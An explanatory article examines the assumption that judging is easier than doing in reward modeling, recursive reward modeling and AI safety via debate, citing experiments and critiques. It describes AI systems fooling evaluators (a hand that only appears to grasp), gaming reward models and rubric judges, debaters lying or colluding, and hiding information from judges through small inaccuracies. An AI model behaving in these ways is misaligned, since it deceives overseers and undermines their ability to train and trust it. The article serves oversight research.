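# The premise that evaluation is easier than generation in reward modeling and debate

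## What did the two 2018 proposals ask people to judge?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as the people who build and use them intend. In one common approach, a person judges how well a system has done a task, and training adjusts the system to do more of what the person approved. The person does not need to be able to do the task but must be able to tell good work from bad, which gets harder as AI systems take on harder tasks.

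Two 2018 papers dealt with this constraint in different ways. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), published by OpenAI in May, proposed that AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), published by DeepMind in November, set out a programme for learning what a user wants from the user's feedback and then training a system to deliver it. Both proposals draw on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which reported an experiment that five of the nine authors had run together. Leike and colleagues credit the debate paper with first drawing an analogy between supervising an AI system and checking solutions in complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are.

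### Why not write the goal down?

Both proposals rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward for what it does, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect a larger total. The rule that computes the reward is called the reward function. Leike and colleagues point out that games come with such a rule, since an Atari game keeps score and a board game has a winner, but tasks like answering emails, engineering software and running a business do not. The goal of these tasks exists only in the intentions of the user, who may understand it only implicitly.

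Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward function has to take the robot's sensor readings as input, and it is not at all clear what formula over camera pixels and joint angles would identify a well-scrambled egg. A designer can write a rough approximation, but the agent may maximise it without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could turn off its camera.

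Penalising every strategy that people failed to foresee would not help either. Leike and colleagues recall Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. An agent that exploits a bug in its simulator has also found a high-scoring strategy that nobody expected. The two cases differ only in whether the strategy fits the user's intention, which the designer did not manage to write down.

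Another option is to show the agent what to do and let it copy the demonstration or infer a reward function from it. Christiano and colleagues note that this fails for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one, because no person can easily produce the right movements. Also, an agent that copies a person perfectly performs only as well as that person. Feedback on the agent's own attempts avoids both problems if the person can tell a better attempt from a worse one.

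### A ladder of supervision

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a person can contribute to training. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image or picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and an agent can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are too difficult for a person to perform, but a person can still judge the result. Their example, from the 2017 experiment, is a robot doing a backflip.

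The robot, called Hopper, was simulated. Its evaluators watched pairs of short video clips and said which looked more like a backflip, without having to know which forces to apply at its joints. After 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and do it again. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, reports that the team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and that the resulting flip was much less elegant. Judging clips took less time and produced a better flip than writing the reward function, but this is thin evidence for anything general because it covers a single stunt and the researchers themselves were the evaluators.

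The same post reports that evaluators misjudged an agent that was supposed to grasp an object with a robot hand. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. Someone standing in the room could judge a grasp about as easily as a backflip, but the evaluators were watching through one camera, so whether people can judge a task depends partly on what they can see. Something similar may have happened in the Atari game Qbert, where an agent trained on real human feedback never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game are confusing to evaluate.

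For still harder tasks, a person cannot judge the finished work without help, because the behaviour may be too hard to follow or an answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, mentions an agent in a computer security environment and another that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. One could train a system to point out flaws in answers as well as to give answers, but the person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real. The criticism may itself be flawed, so someone has to point that out, and that objection may be flawed in turn. Irving and colleagues see debate as the natural limit of this sequence.

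Basic reward modeling is for tasks that people can judge unaided, while debate is meant for tasks where they need help. To extend reward modeling to these harder tasks, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling, in which agents already trained with reward modeling help the user evaluate the next, more capable agent.

### The reward modeling loop

In reward modeling, the user gives feedback on samples of the agent's behaviour. A second program, the reward model, learns from this feedback to predict how the user would score other behaviour. The agent trains by reinforcement learning, with these predictions as its rewards, and its new behaviour provides more samples for the user to judge. All of these steps run concurrently. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating the "What?" from the "How?", because the user teaches the agent what to achieve and the agent works out how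 to achieve it.

They leave the form of the feedback open. The 2017 experiment asked people to compare pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, which they found easier to do consistently than giving absolute scores. The evaluator could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair.

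To learn from these choices, the reward model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip and adds the rewards up. Write *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the totals of the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give a probability of one half. If the first clip is ahead by one unit, the probability rises to about 73 percent. Chess ratings similarly translate a difference in points into a chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The researchers also included a 10 percent chance that the evaluator answers at random, because people still make some mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

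The reward model is meant to save human time, since reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too many for people to watch. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions with their environments. Hopper trained on about 70 hours of simulated experience with one hour of human attention.

People need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains. When the researchers collected all the feedback at the start for the game Pong, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. People who are still giving feedback can see this behaviour and mark it down.

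The loop is now used well beyond simulated robots. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) lists reinforcement learning on human preference data (RLHF) among the methods for reducing harm from current AI systems.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues define the simplest version of debate, with two agents and one human judge, in five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
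3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge sees the whole debate and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" considered rewarding both agents when both seem honest, but rejected this because the agents could then collude on two lies that sound consistent. Under zero-sum scoring, one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, so an agent gains by exposing its opponent.

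The agents improve by self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did at Go. At first each copy only has to beat an opponent that talks at random, and its opponents get stronger as it does. Self-play also keeps the sides evenly matched, which matters because an agent much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute.

The judge follows an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. It does not end when the judge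 feels certain, since a judge who had forgotten about passports would have felt certain about Bali as soon as Bob suggested it. The agents also may not change their answers. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

The judge never hears most of the facts relevant to the question, such as the beaches in Bali, the summer weather in Alaska or the month of the year. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree with far too many branches to show anyone, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues hope that strong opponents will steer towards the path that decides the question. They compare this with Go. If AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, recommends a move, only a person roughly as strong as AlphaZero can assess it. But another copy of the program can play a countermove, the first can answer it, and at the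 end of the game a novice can count the score.

The comparison with Go makes debate look a little easier to judge than it is, because the rules of Go determine who has won a finished game, while a person has to assess the claim at the end of a debate. OpenAI's post concedes that people may judge badly even after the agents have narrowed a dispute to its simplest facts, either because they lack the ability or because they believe what they want to believe.

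After training, users do not have to watch debates, since the system can stop after the second step and give its answer. Even during training, a person need not judge every debate. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human verdicts, as in the 2017 experiment, so a debate system may well contain a reward model. Debate differs from plain reward modeling in that the person judges an argument about the answer, between two agents that may both have far more knowledge than the judge, rather than an agent's work itself.

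The worry about overseers who cannot tell good work from bad predates both 2018 proposals. It was discussed in 2016 as scalable oversight, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes as making effective use of limited human oversight. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed it as informed oversight, the problem of training a system to act in ways that help an overseer assess it accurately. By 2022, when Bowman and colleagues published *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, scalable oversight had come to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers are still revising debate for that purpose, as in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented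 case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

Human evaluators taught Hopper, a simulated robot, to do a backflip even though they didn't know how to control its joints. In the same kind of training, people watching a robot hand rewarded it when it only appeared to grasp an object. These results raise the question of when a judge can train a system more capable than the judge.

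## What does the reward modeling agenda assume, and what depends on it?

A person can train a system more capable than themselves only if judging is easier than doing, at least in some sense. Leike and colleagues make this Assumption 2 of their agenda, stating that "for many tasks we want to solve", the "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Assumption 1 is that machine learning can capture a user's intentions accurately enough. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, Leike called a shorter version of Assumption 2, that evaluation is easier than behaviour, the central claim of reward modeling.

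Leike and colleagues do not claim to have shown that Assumption 2 is true. They present a research direction that may not succeed, and warn readers not to take it for a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

The assumption doesn't specify which tasks count among the "many tasks", though the paper names yes/no questions as an exception. "Outcomes" means that the user judges what the agent brought about, not each action it took, so an attempt must produce an outcome before the agent can learn from it. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, gave the example of an agent that teaches mathematics to children. Each attempt would take days or months to produce anything a user could evaluate.

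"Easier" could mean requiring less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or it could refer to the formal notions of difficulty in complexity theory. A task can be easy by one of these measures and hard by another. For example, checking a thousand pages of arithmetic takes no insight but a lot of labour.

### Three things "easier" could mean

Even with one measure fixed, Assumption 2 could mean that evaluation takes fewer resources than generation, that the person who has to evaluate is able to do so, or that the person's evaluation stays accurate when an agent trains to score well on it. The paper does not separate these claims when it states the assumption, and the first can be true while the other two are false.

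Suppose ten programmers need two years to write a bank's payment software, and ten experts need six months to check it thoroughly. Evaluation then takes a quarter of the labour, but the bank's manager, who has to approve the software, still can't do it, because she cannot program and has only one afternoon. She could send a few test payments and see whether they arrive, but she would learn little about the software's security.

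Her afternoon test may still be a fair guide to software from ordinary programmers, since those who get the payments right have usually been careful with the rest. The test stops being a fair guide if an agent is trained on her approval. Training then rewards whatever makes the test go well, including hiding errors, and doesn't reward security that she cannot see. Her verdicts therefore become less accurate as training continues.

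Leike and colleagues discuss both difficulties under other headings. They accept that unaided people cannot evaluate some outcomes, because the subject is too technical (machine code), too complex (a corporate network or a folded protein) or too slow to show its effects (a new gene in an ecosystem). They also discuss reward gaming, in which the reward function wrongly gives an agent a high reward for behaviour the user does not want. They write that whether researchers can overcome this in practice is "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

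Leike described a case of reward gaming to the Future of Life Institute. In the Atari game Hero, the player scores by shooting spiders with a laser. One agent learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and turn away, so that the shot missed. The reward model gave the agent a reward as if the shot were about to hit, and because the spider survived, the agent could do it again. Anybody watching could see that the spider was still alive, so the error was not in human judgment but in the reward model's copy of it, which the agent trains on. Leike's remedy, as for the long rallies in Pong, is continued human feedback.

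In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a judge's accuracy changes under this kind of pressure. They trained a language model to answer medical and scientific questions. A second model scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and the score served as the reward. A panel of three stronger models checked the same answers but had no influence on training.

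The weaker of two checkers, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83 percent of the medical criteria when it judged answers from the untrained model. As training went on, it credited criteria that it had not credited before. All three panel models rejected 39 percent of these new credits early in training and 65 percent by the end. With a stronger checker, which had agreed with the panel on 92 percent of the criteria, the share did not rise, staying between 15 and 21 percent. The judges were all models, and the panel can be wrong too. Still, the experiment shows that a checker's accuracy on ordinary answers can be a poor guide to its accuracy on answers that a system has learned to write for it.

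### What the assumption is used for

A game of Go can last more than a hundred moves, and some matter much more than others. Working out which actions led to a result is called the credit assignment problem. A person who demonstrates a task, or who rates each action by how much it will help later, has to solve this problem at least roughly. In reward modeling, the user judges the result, and the reinforcement learning algorithm works out which actions to repeat. Leike and colleagues conclude that if Assumption 2 is true, teaching a reward function is easier than performing the task. A user who has some idea of how to succeed can still pass it on by rewarding steps in that direction.

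Evaluating outcomes works well for Go, where the result is clear. It works less well where a good result has many possible causes. A company may have had a good year because of its new strategy or because the whole market rose. A user who wants to reward the strategy has to work out which, and so faces the credit assignment problem again.

Assumption 2 also explains how an agent could exceed its teacher, whereas an imitator is limited by what it copies. Leike and colleagues note that when imitation does lead to superhuman performance, it typically does so by carrying out human actions faster and more consistently. They also doubt that a person's actions reveal enough of the thinking behind them. For example, someone may solve a problem by noticing an analogy with a different field, but a record of their actions would not contain the analogy. Imitation also requires demonstrations from experts,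 while non-experts can often give feedback.

An agent that learns from feedback can try things that its user would never have thought of. But the user has to tell a good surprise from an exploit, so it is not enough for judging to be easier than doing. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) similarly argues that recursive reward modeling can reach ideas that no human would produce and learn long-term strategies, both of which make it more competitive and potentially more dangerous.

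The paper also concludes that, under Assumption 2, the reward model should be easier to interpret and debug than the policy, the part of the agent that chooses its actions. This does not follow directly. Assumption 2 compares two kinds of work that people do, but the reward model and the policy are neural networks, and a network that has learned an easy task may still be hard to understand. The conclusion needs the extra premise that networks that learn easier tasks are easier for people to interpret. Shah thought a specification of what to do would probably be easier to inspect than learned behaviour, but he called the benefits of separating the two "fairly speculative".

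Researchers can at least test a reward model separately from the agent. Leike and colleagues reproduce a comparison of learned rewards with real scores in nine Atari games. The two matched well in some games, including Beamrider and Hero, and poorly in others, including Breakout and Private Eye. But an agent playing Hero also exploited a reward model by shooting past spiders, so a good match in one test does not rule out loopholes.

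The comparison was possible because Atari games keep score. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people mostly use reward modeling when they do not have the true reward function. To test the reward model, they have to train an agent on it and ask people whether they approve of the result. Human approval was also the training signal, so people are likely to miss in the test any mistake they made in training.

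### Recursive reward modeling

Recursive reward modeling, the paper's proposal for outcomes that are too hard for the user to judge alone, applies Assumption 2 repeatedly. The user first trains an agent, *A*₁, on a task that the user can judge. *A*₁ then helps the user judge *A*₂'s work as it learns a harder task, *A*₂ helps the user judge *A*₃, and so on. A helper might summarise a large amount of material, supply background information, solve a sub-problem that the user has split off, or interpret what is happening inside the new agent.

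Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to write a fantasy novel. The user would have to read the whole book to give a single piece of feedback, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of feedback. So other agents help the user by summarising the plot, checking spelling and grammar, describing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. Each helper deals with one aspect of the book and writes far less than a novel. Most educated people could do this work, though few could write a good novel, so a user can train the helpers with ordinary reward modeling.

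In the paper's other example, an agent runs a series of experiments and writes an academic paper about them. Helpers review whether the agent performed the experiments correctly, whether the text is clear, whether the result is new and interesting, and whether the conclusions match the data. The paper argues that evaluation is easier here because writing an excellent paper takes expertise, brilliance and hard work, while peer reviewers assess papers routinely.

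The user still has to judge the helpers' reports. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike explains why this may be manageable. People often miss subtle bugs in a large body of code, but if a model points to a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it would have been.

For a task with several levels, the user plans from the top down and trains agents from the bottom up. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Leike gave the example of an agent that designs computer chips. Even an expert could not understand the whole design, but the user knows which properties matter, such as how fast the chip computes and how hot it gets. The user assigns a helper to each property. The helper for heat writes a report, and if that report is also too hard to judge, the user asks what would make it a good report and assigns further helpers to those questions. This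 continues until a person can judge every remaining task directly.

Training starts with those tasks and works upwards. Finally, the developers train a single model to predict the verdict that the whole tree of people and helpers would reach, and this model supplies the chip designer's reward. Leike thought three to five levels would be enough for many tasks.

### Why each helper needs an easier task

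If the heat report were as hard to judge as the chip, it would not help the user. Breaking the task down would then never lead to work that a person can judge, and the training would have nothing to start from. So Leike and colleagues require each helper's task to be simpler than the task it helps to judge and to lie in a narrower domain. They expect the helper's task to be simpler because of Assumption 2, since the helper evaluates work that another agent has to produce. The domain is narrower because the helper looks at only one aspect of that work.

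Assumption 2 does not specify how much easier evaluation is than generation, and the amount matters a great deal. Suppose a task takes 1,000 hours of expert work and each level of helpers halves the difficulty. After five levels, about 31 hours of work remain, which a person might manage. If each level removes only a tenth of the difficulty, evaluation is still easier than generation at every level, but about 590 hours remain after five levels.

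There is some evidence that the bottom level is easy to misjudge. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a related method that also builds up from small pieces of a large task. The researchers write that they should have made the smallest pieces smaller. Reward modeling worked less well on those pieces than it did in earlier research on summarising shorter texts.

The recursion was still only an idea in 2019. Leike said it was hard to test because this requires a task that people cannot judge unaided but existing systems can learn, and few tasks meet both conditions. He suggested an artificial test using chess. An amateur may struggle to see whether a position is checkmate, so a helper could colour the squares under threat. But machines already play chess well, so success would not look impressive.

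Shah also doubted that recursive reward modeling is as recursive as its name suggests. In debate, an argument breaks down into smaller arguments, but describing the characters in a novel is a different kind of task from writing one. This difference may also mean the method takes more work, because helpers that can judge novels are not much use for judging chips.

### Why the breakdown must leave nothing out

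The user has to combine the helpers' reports into one evaluation, and Leike and colleagues say that together these reports must cover everything the user cares about. If the reports omit an aspect, the new agent may push that aspect in any direction. For example, if nobody checks whether the fantasy novel is original, an agent could copy a published novel and do well on spelling, plot, characters and prose. The omission would matter less with a human author, who knows without being told that the book should be new.

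*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) studies a mathematical version of this problem. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's reward function includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the agent can raise the included attributes by using up the others. Zhuang derives conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off if this continues indefinitely. The person can do better by updating the reward function along the way, which supports the paper's advice to keep giving feedback during training.

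Mahmoud and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem in their rubric experiment. Even with the stronger checker, model judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, while model judges without a rubric preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The researchers suspect this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, but their evidence is only correlational.

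A complete list can also fail if the user combines the reports badly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds that when a reward adds up scores on separate criteria, an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the loss on easier ones. If correctness earns three points and five matters of style earn one point each, a wrong answer in perfect style scores five out of eight, the same as a correct answer with only two of the stylistic features.

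To help a user notice what a breakdown is missing, Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose it and another criticise it by naming aspects it omits. They also suggest judging a breakdown by what happens in the real world when people rely on it. In 2019 Leike expected human experts to write the breakdowns for a long time, and he placed agents that propose them in the "very, very far future". Language models now write rubrics, which are a simple form of breakdown, and *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing defects in them before training begins. But an aspect that neither the user nor the agents have thought of will still be missing from the breakdown.

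### Do errors accumulate?

Leike and colleagues compare the argument for recursive reward modeling to a proof by induction. To prove a statement about all natural numbers, a mathematician shows that it holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next. The argument for recursive reward modeling starts with *A*₁, which is aligned because the user could judge its work directly. If *A*₁ is aligned, its help is trustworthy, so the user can judge *A*₂ well enough to align it too, and the same reasoning applies to every later agent.

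They say this argument holds only if reward modeling does produce aligned agents and errors accumulate only up to a limit. The second condition is necessary because an agent can be slightly misaligned, whereas a mathematical statement is either true or false. Leike said in 2019 that none of the helpers would be perfect, if only because the people who train them sometimes make mistakes. If the bottom level is slightly inaccurate, the next level learns from that signal and may be even less accurate.

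The paper gives no formula for this, but a simple one shows what is at stake. Let *e*ₖ be the error rate of the agent at level *k*. Let *δ* be the error that training would add even if the helpers were perfect, and let *a* be the factor by which a helper's errors carry over to the next agent. Then

$$e_k = \delta + a\,e_{k-1}, \qquad e_1 = \delta$$

The induction works only if errors shrink as they pass upwards. If *δ* is 1 percent and half of a helper's error carries over (*a* = ½), the error rate stays below 2 percent no matter how many levels there are. With the same *δ*, the fifth agent's error rate is 5 percent if all of the helper's error carries over (*a* = 1) and 31 percent if the error doubles at each level (*a* = 2).

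Leike and colleagues ask whether training can be set up so that small mistakes shrink. They suggest using several helpers instead of one, or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. Using several helpers works best if they make different mistakes, which is less likely if they learned from the same people. The question matters more with each added level, because the user leaves more of the details of the evaluation to the helpers. In the 2019 interview, Leike said his team had not yet done much work on this question.

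In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled a chain in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which people then trust to oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and five steps that each succeed 95 percent of the time will all succeed only 77 percent of the time. Adding steps can still help because it narrows the gap in ability between each overseer and the system it oversees, so Engels and colleagues looked for the number of steps with the best overall chance of success. When the final system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer on a chess-style rating scale, the chance of success ranged from 9 percent to 52 percent across four test games. The overseen systems in these games were trying to defeat their overseers, which makes oversight harder than if they merely made mistakes.

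## What does debate assume instead?

Recursive reward modeling starts from tasks that a person can judge alone, but debate is for answers whose flaws the person may miss, such as the passport problem with Bali. Irving and colleagues therefore rely on a premise about the two agents: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They call this their central claim and write that whether it is true in any particular setting "is empirical".

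"Harder to lie" must mean harder to win the debate with a lie, since merely saying something false is easy. Refuting a lie means convincing the judge that it is false, so a refutation that only another AI system could follow would not count. The claim can therefore be true for an expert judge and false for a layperson judging the same debate.

Assumption 2 compares the user's work with the agent's, while the central claim compares the work of two agents trying to convince the same judge. Debate might therefore help with a question for which Assumption 2 fails. For example, checking a bare "yes" is about as hard as answering the question oneself, but a debate also gives the judge arguments to consider.

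### Other versions of the claim

Leike and colleagues describe debate's central assumption differently, as the claim that it is easier for an agent to tell the truth than to lie. This compares two things the same agent could do, whereas the original version compares a liar with its opponent.

The original claim can be true when the restated one is false. Suppose the judge asks for the prime factors of a 600-digit number. Finding them may take an enormous amount of computation, while making up false factors takes almost none, so lying is much easier than telling the truth. But the opponent can refute the lie by multiplying the false factors together, and the judge can check the result with a computer. The restated claim is therefore false here unless "easier" means "more likely to win". That meaning is closer to what debate needs, because training makes agents do whatever wins. An agent that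 cannot find the factors can also say so, but it then has to convince the judge that its ignorance is justified.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) has another version, that lies are easier to refute than the truth. The comparison with the truth is a condition that the original leaves out. If a judge gives in to every clever objection, refuting a lie is easy, but so is "refuting" the truth, and an agent gains nothing by being honest. If lies are easier to refute, and the judge votes against any debater caught in a lie, then the best debaters should never lie.

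*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that most debate experiments use questions with known answers and treat whoever defends the wrong answer as the liar. But a debater who defends a wrong answer in good faith is mistaken, not lying. These experiments test whether the truth wins, which matters more for the judge, but they don't directly test whether lying is hard. The same paper used subjective questions and asked models which side they preferred to defend. Models were more persuasive when they argued for positions that matched their own beliefs. This fits the central claim, but an agent that argues best for what it believes will also argue well for the false things it believes.

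### Judging debates is easier than debating

Debate also assumes that "judging debates is easier than debating", which Irving and colleagues mention only in passing. This assumption is about the model that learns to predict human verdicts so that people don't have to judge every debate. If judging took as much skill as debating, this model would have to be as capable as the debaters. Irving and colleagues assume that judging takes less skill, so they expect a weaker model to be good enough and to need less data. Developers can check how well the model imitates a person by showing both of them the same debates.

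This is closer to Assumption 2 than the central claim is, because it compares judging with doing. It can also be true when the central claim is false. A small model might learn to predict which of two salesmen a customer will believe, even if the dishonest salesman usually wins. Conversely, if an honest debater can refute every lie about a point of physics, but only in terms that a physicist would understand, debate works with a physicist as judge, but a weaker model may not be able to take the physicist's place. In the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weaker of two checkers became less reliable as a system trained against it, which is a reason for caution about relying on a weaker judge.

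### How one line of argument can stand in for a tree

Suppose there are 500 possible vacation destinations, and the judge can always tell which of two is better. Finding the best one without help takes 499 comparisons, but a debate takes only one. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so Alice can be sure of winning only if she names the best. The judge never considers the other destinations, because Bob has an incentive to search through them.

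The actual judge cannot compare Alaska and Bali so reliably, which is why the debate has to go on to passports and expedited service. If each agent could choose among ten statements at every turn, there would be a million possible six-turn debates, and the judge would follow only one of them.

One debate is evidence about the other possible debates only if both agents choose their best available statement each time. If Bob had a stronger objection to Alaska than suggesting Bali, he should have used it. Irving and colleagues use a theorem from complexity theory to support the idea that one debate can be enough, but the theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake.

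The rule against switching answers follows from this. If Alice could replace Alaska with Hawaii after hearing about Bali, she would not need a good first answer, and Bob would gain nothing by showing that Alaska was a poor choice. The first answer is also the one users will see after training. Irving and colleagues admit that the rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they are considering the end of training, when each agent should already be using the best arguments available.

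In a 2018 online discussion with Irving and colleagues, one reader objected that the vacation debate was unrealistic because Alice would not bring up the passport if she knew that Bob had a good reply. Irving agreed that the example was "overly simple". The reader also asked what a debate would look like if honesty were the best strategy, since both agents would probably give the same answer. Irving replied that the rest of the game doesn't matter once both agents have given the same true answer. The important questions, he said, are how they behave when they are close to this point and whether they might settle on a shared answer that is slightly wrong.

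The rule that an agent only has to refute one of its opponent's points also keeps debates short. In competitive debating, by contrast, a team loses marks for every argument it leaves unanswered. Judges may find the one-point rule hard to follow. If Bob makes a moving point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still side with Bob.

The rule also works poorly for a case built from many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that agents state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the agent has overstated it. The reader in the 2018 discussion replied that even an honest agent will be too confident about some pieces, and that its opponent can find the worst of these and attack only that one. One of Irving's co-authors was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could solve this.

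### What else has to be true?

Even if the central claim is true, honesty may not be the best strategy for a whole debate. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use a simple mathematical model to ask whether preventing lies about individual facts is enough to make debate produce a true answer. In the model, the world consists of many separate facts, all visible to the debaters. Each debater reveals one fact per round, and the judge correctly updates a belief about the answer. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. Debaters never lie about individual facts, because the model assumes that the opponent would point out the lie and the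 judge would check and punish it.

A debate is long enough if the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, because either debater can then reveal all of them. In a shorter debate, the true answer can lose. Suppose two debaters can see the results of ten fair coin tosses, and the question is whether the number of heads is even. In nine rounds, an honest debater can reveal only nine coins, and the opponent can use its turns to reveal irrelevant facts. After seeing nine coins, the judge knows no more about the answer than at the start, so the answer "fifty-fifty" beats the true one. With a tenth round, the honest debater can reveal the last coin and win.

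A practical version of this problem came up in the 2018 discussion. If debates have to be short, an agent that writes software may choose a small, fast program over a well-designed one, because speed is easier to demonstrate than good design. Irving replied that one could also call this a preference for answers people can be confident in. He thought the important question was whether short debates produce misleading answers or only less precise ones, including "I don't know."

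Even two honest agents have to choose which true things to say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that an agent can use this freedom for a purpose of its own. For example, if Alice has several good arguments for Alaska, she could always pick the one that makes a particular airline look good. The judge would still reach the right verdict about the vacation. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and small inaccuracies do not affect who wins. The debater can use these inaccuracies to pass on information about an unrelated matter. Each report carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

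Training also has to find the honest equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees this, although self-play has worked well in games. In one failure they describe, both agents could learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because neither encounters any. One agent might then start lying again and win for a while. Training against older versions of the agents can sometimes prevent such cycles. Real agents will also only come close to the best strategy, and Irving and colleagues call their hope that nearly optimal agents will be honest "far from a solid argument".

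Finally, debate requires the agents to be about equally strong. Self-play, in which the same model argues both sides, is supposed to ensure this, but one of Irving's co-authors thought it was not a large advantage, since a model may be better at arguing one side of a question than the other.

The agents also need access to the same information. A participant in the 2018 discussion imagined a supplier who claims to make its product from baby unicorns. A rival that has never seen the supplier's factory cannot disprove the claim. An AI agent could create similar private information by running a long calculation that its opponent has no time to repeat. Even equally strong agents with the same information may fail to find the flaw in a long argument, a problem that researchers later named obfuscated arguments.

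### The MNIST experiment

The only formal experiment in the debate paper uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from 4 or 6 non-black pixels picked at random. They then showed the whole image to two agents, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. After both agents had declared their digits, they took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen 4 or 6. The winner was the agent whose digit the judge rated as more likely.

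For each image, the researchers played nine games, one for each wrong digit, and gave the honest agent credit only if it won all nine. A judge that tossed a coin in every game would give the honest agent credit for only about one image in 500, so narrowing ten options down to two does not by itself explain the agent's success.

In a harder version, the liar did not have to declare a digit. The judge could choose any of the ten digits, and every wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. The table gives the average of the games in which the honest agent went first and those in which it went second.

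| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest agent wins, liar does not declare a digit | Honest agent wins, liar declares a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar declare a digit matters a great deal, because otherwise the liar can start by making a 5 look like a 6 and then switch to an 8 if the honest agent's pixels make that easier. Alice would have the same advantage if she could switch from Alaska to Hawaii.

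The order of play also affected how often the honest agent won. With 4 pixels, when the liar did not have to declare a digit, the honest agent won 51.0 percent of the time going first and 68.4 percent going second. When the liar had to declare a digit, the gap shrank to about three points. For debates with people, the researchers suggest reducing such an advantage by holding each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time.

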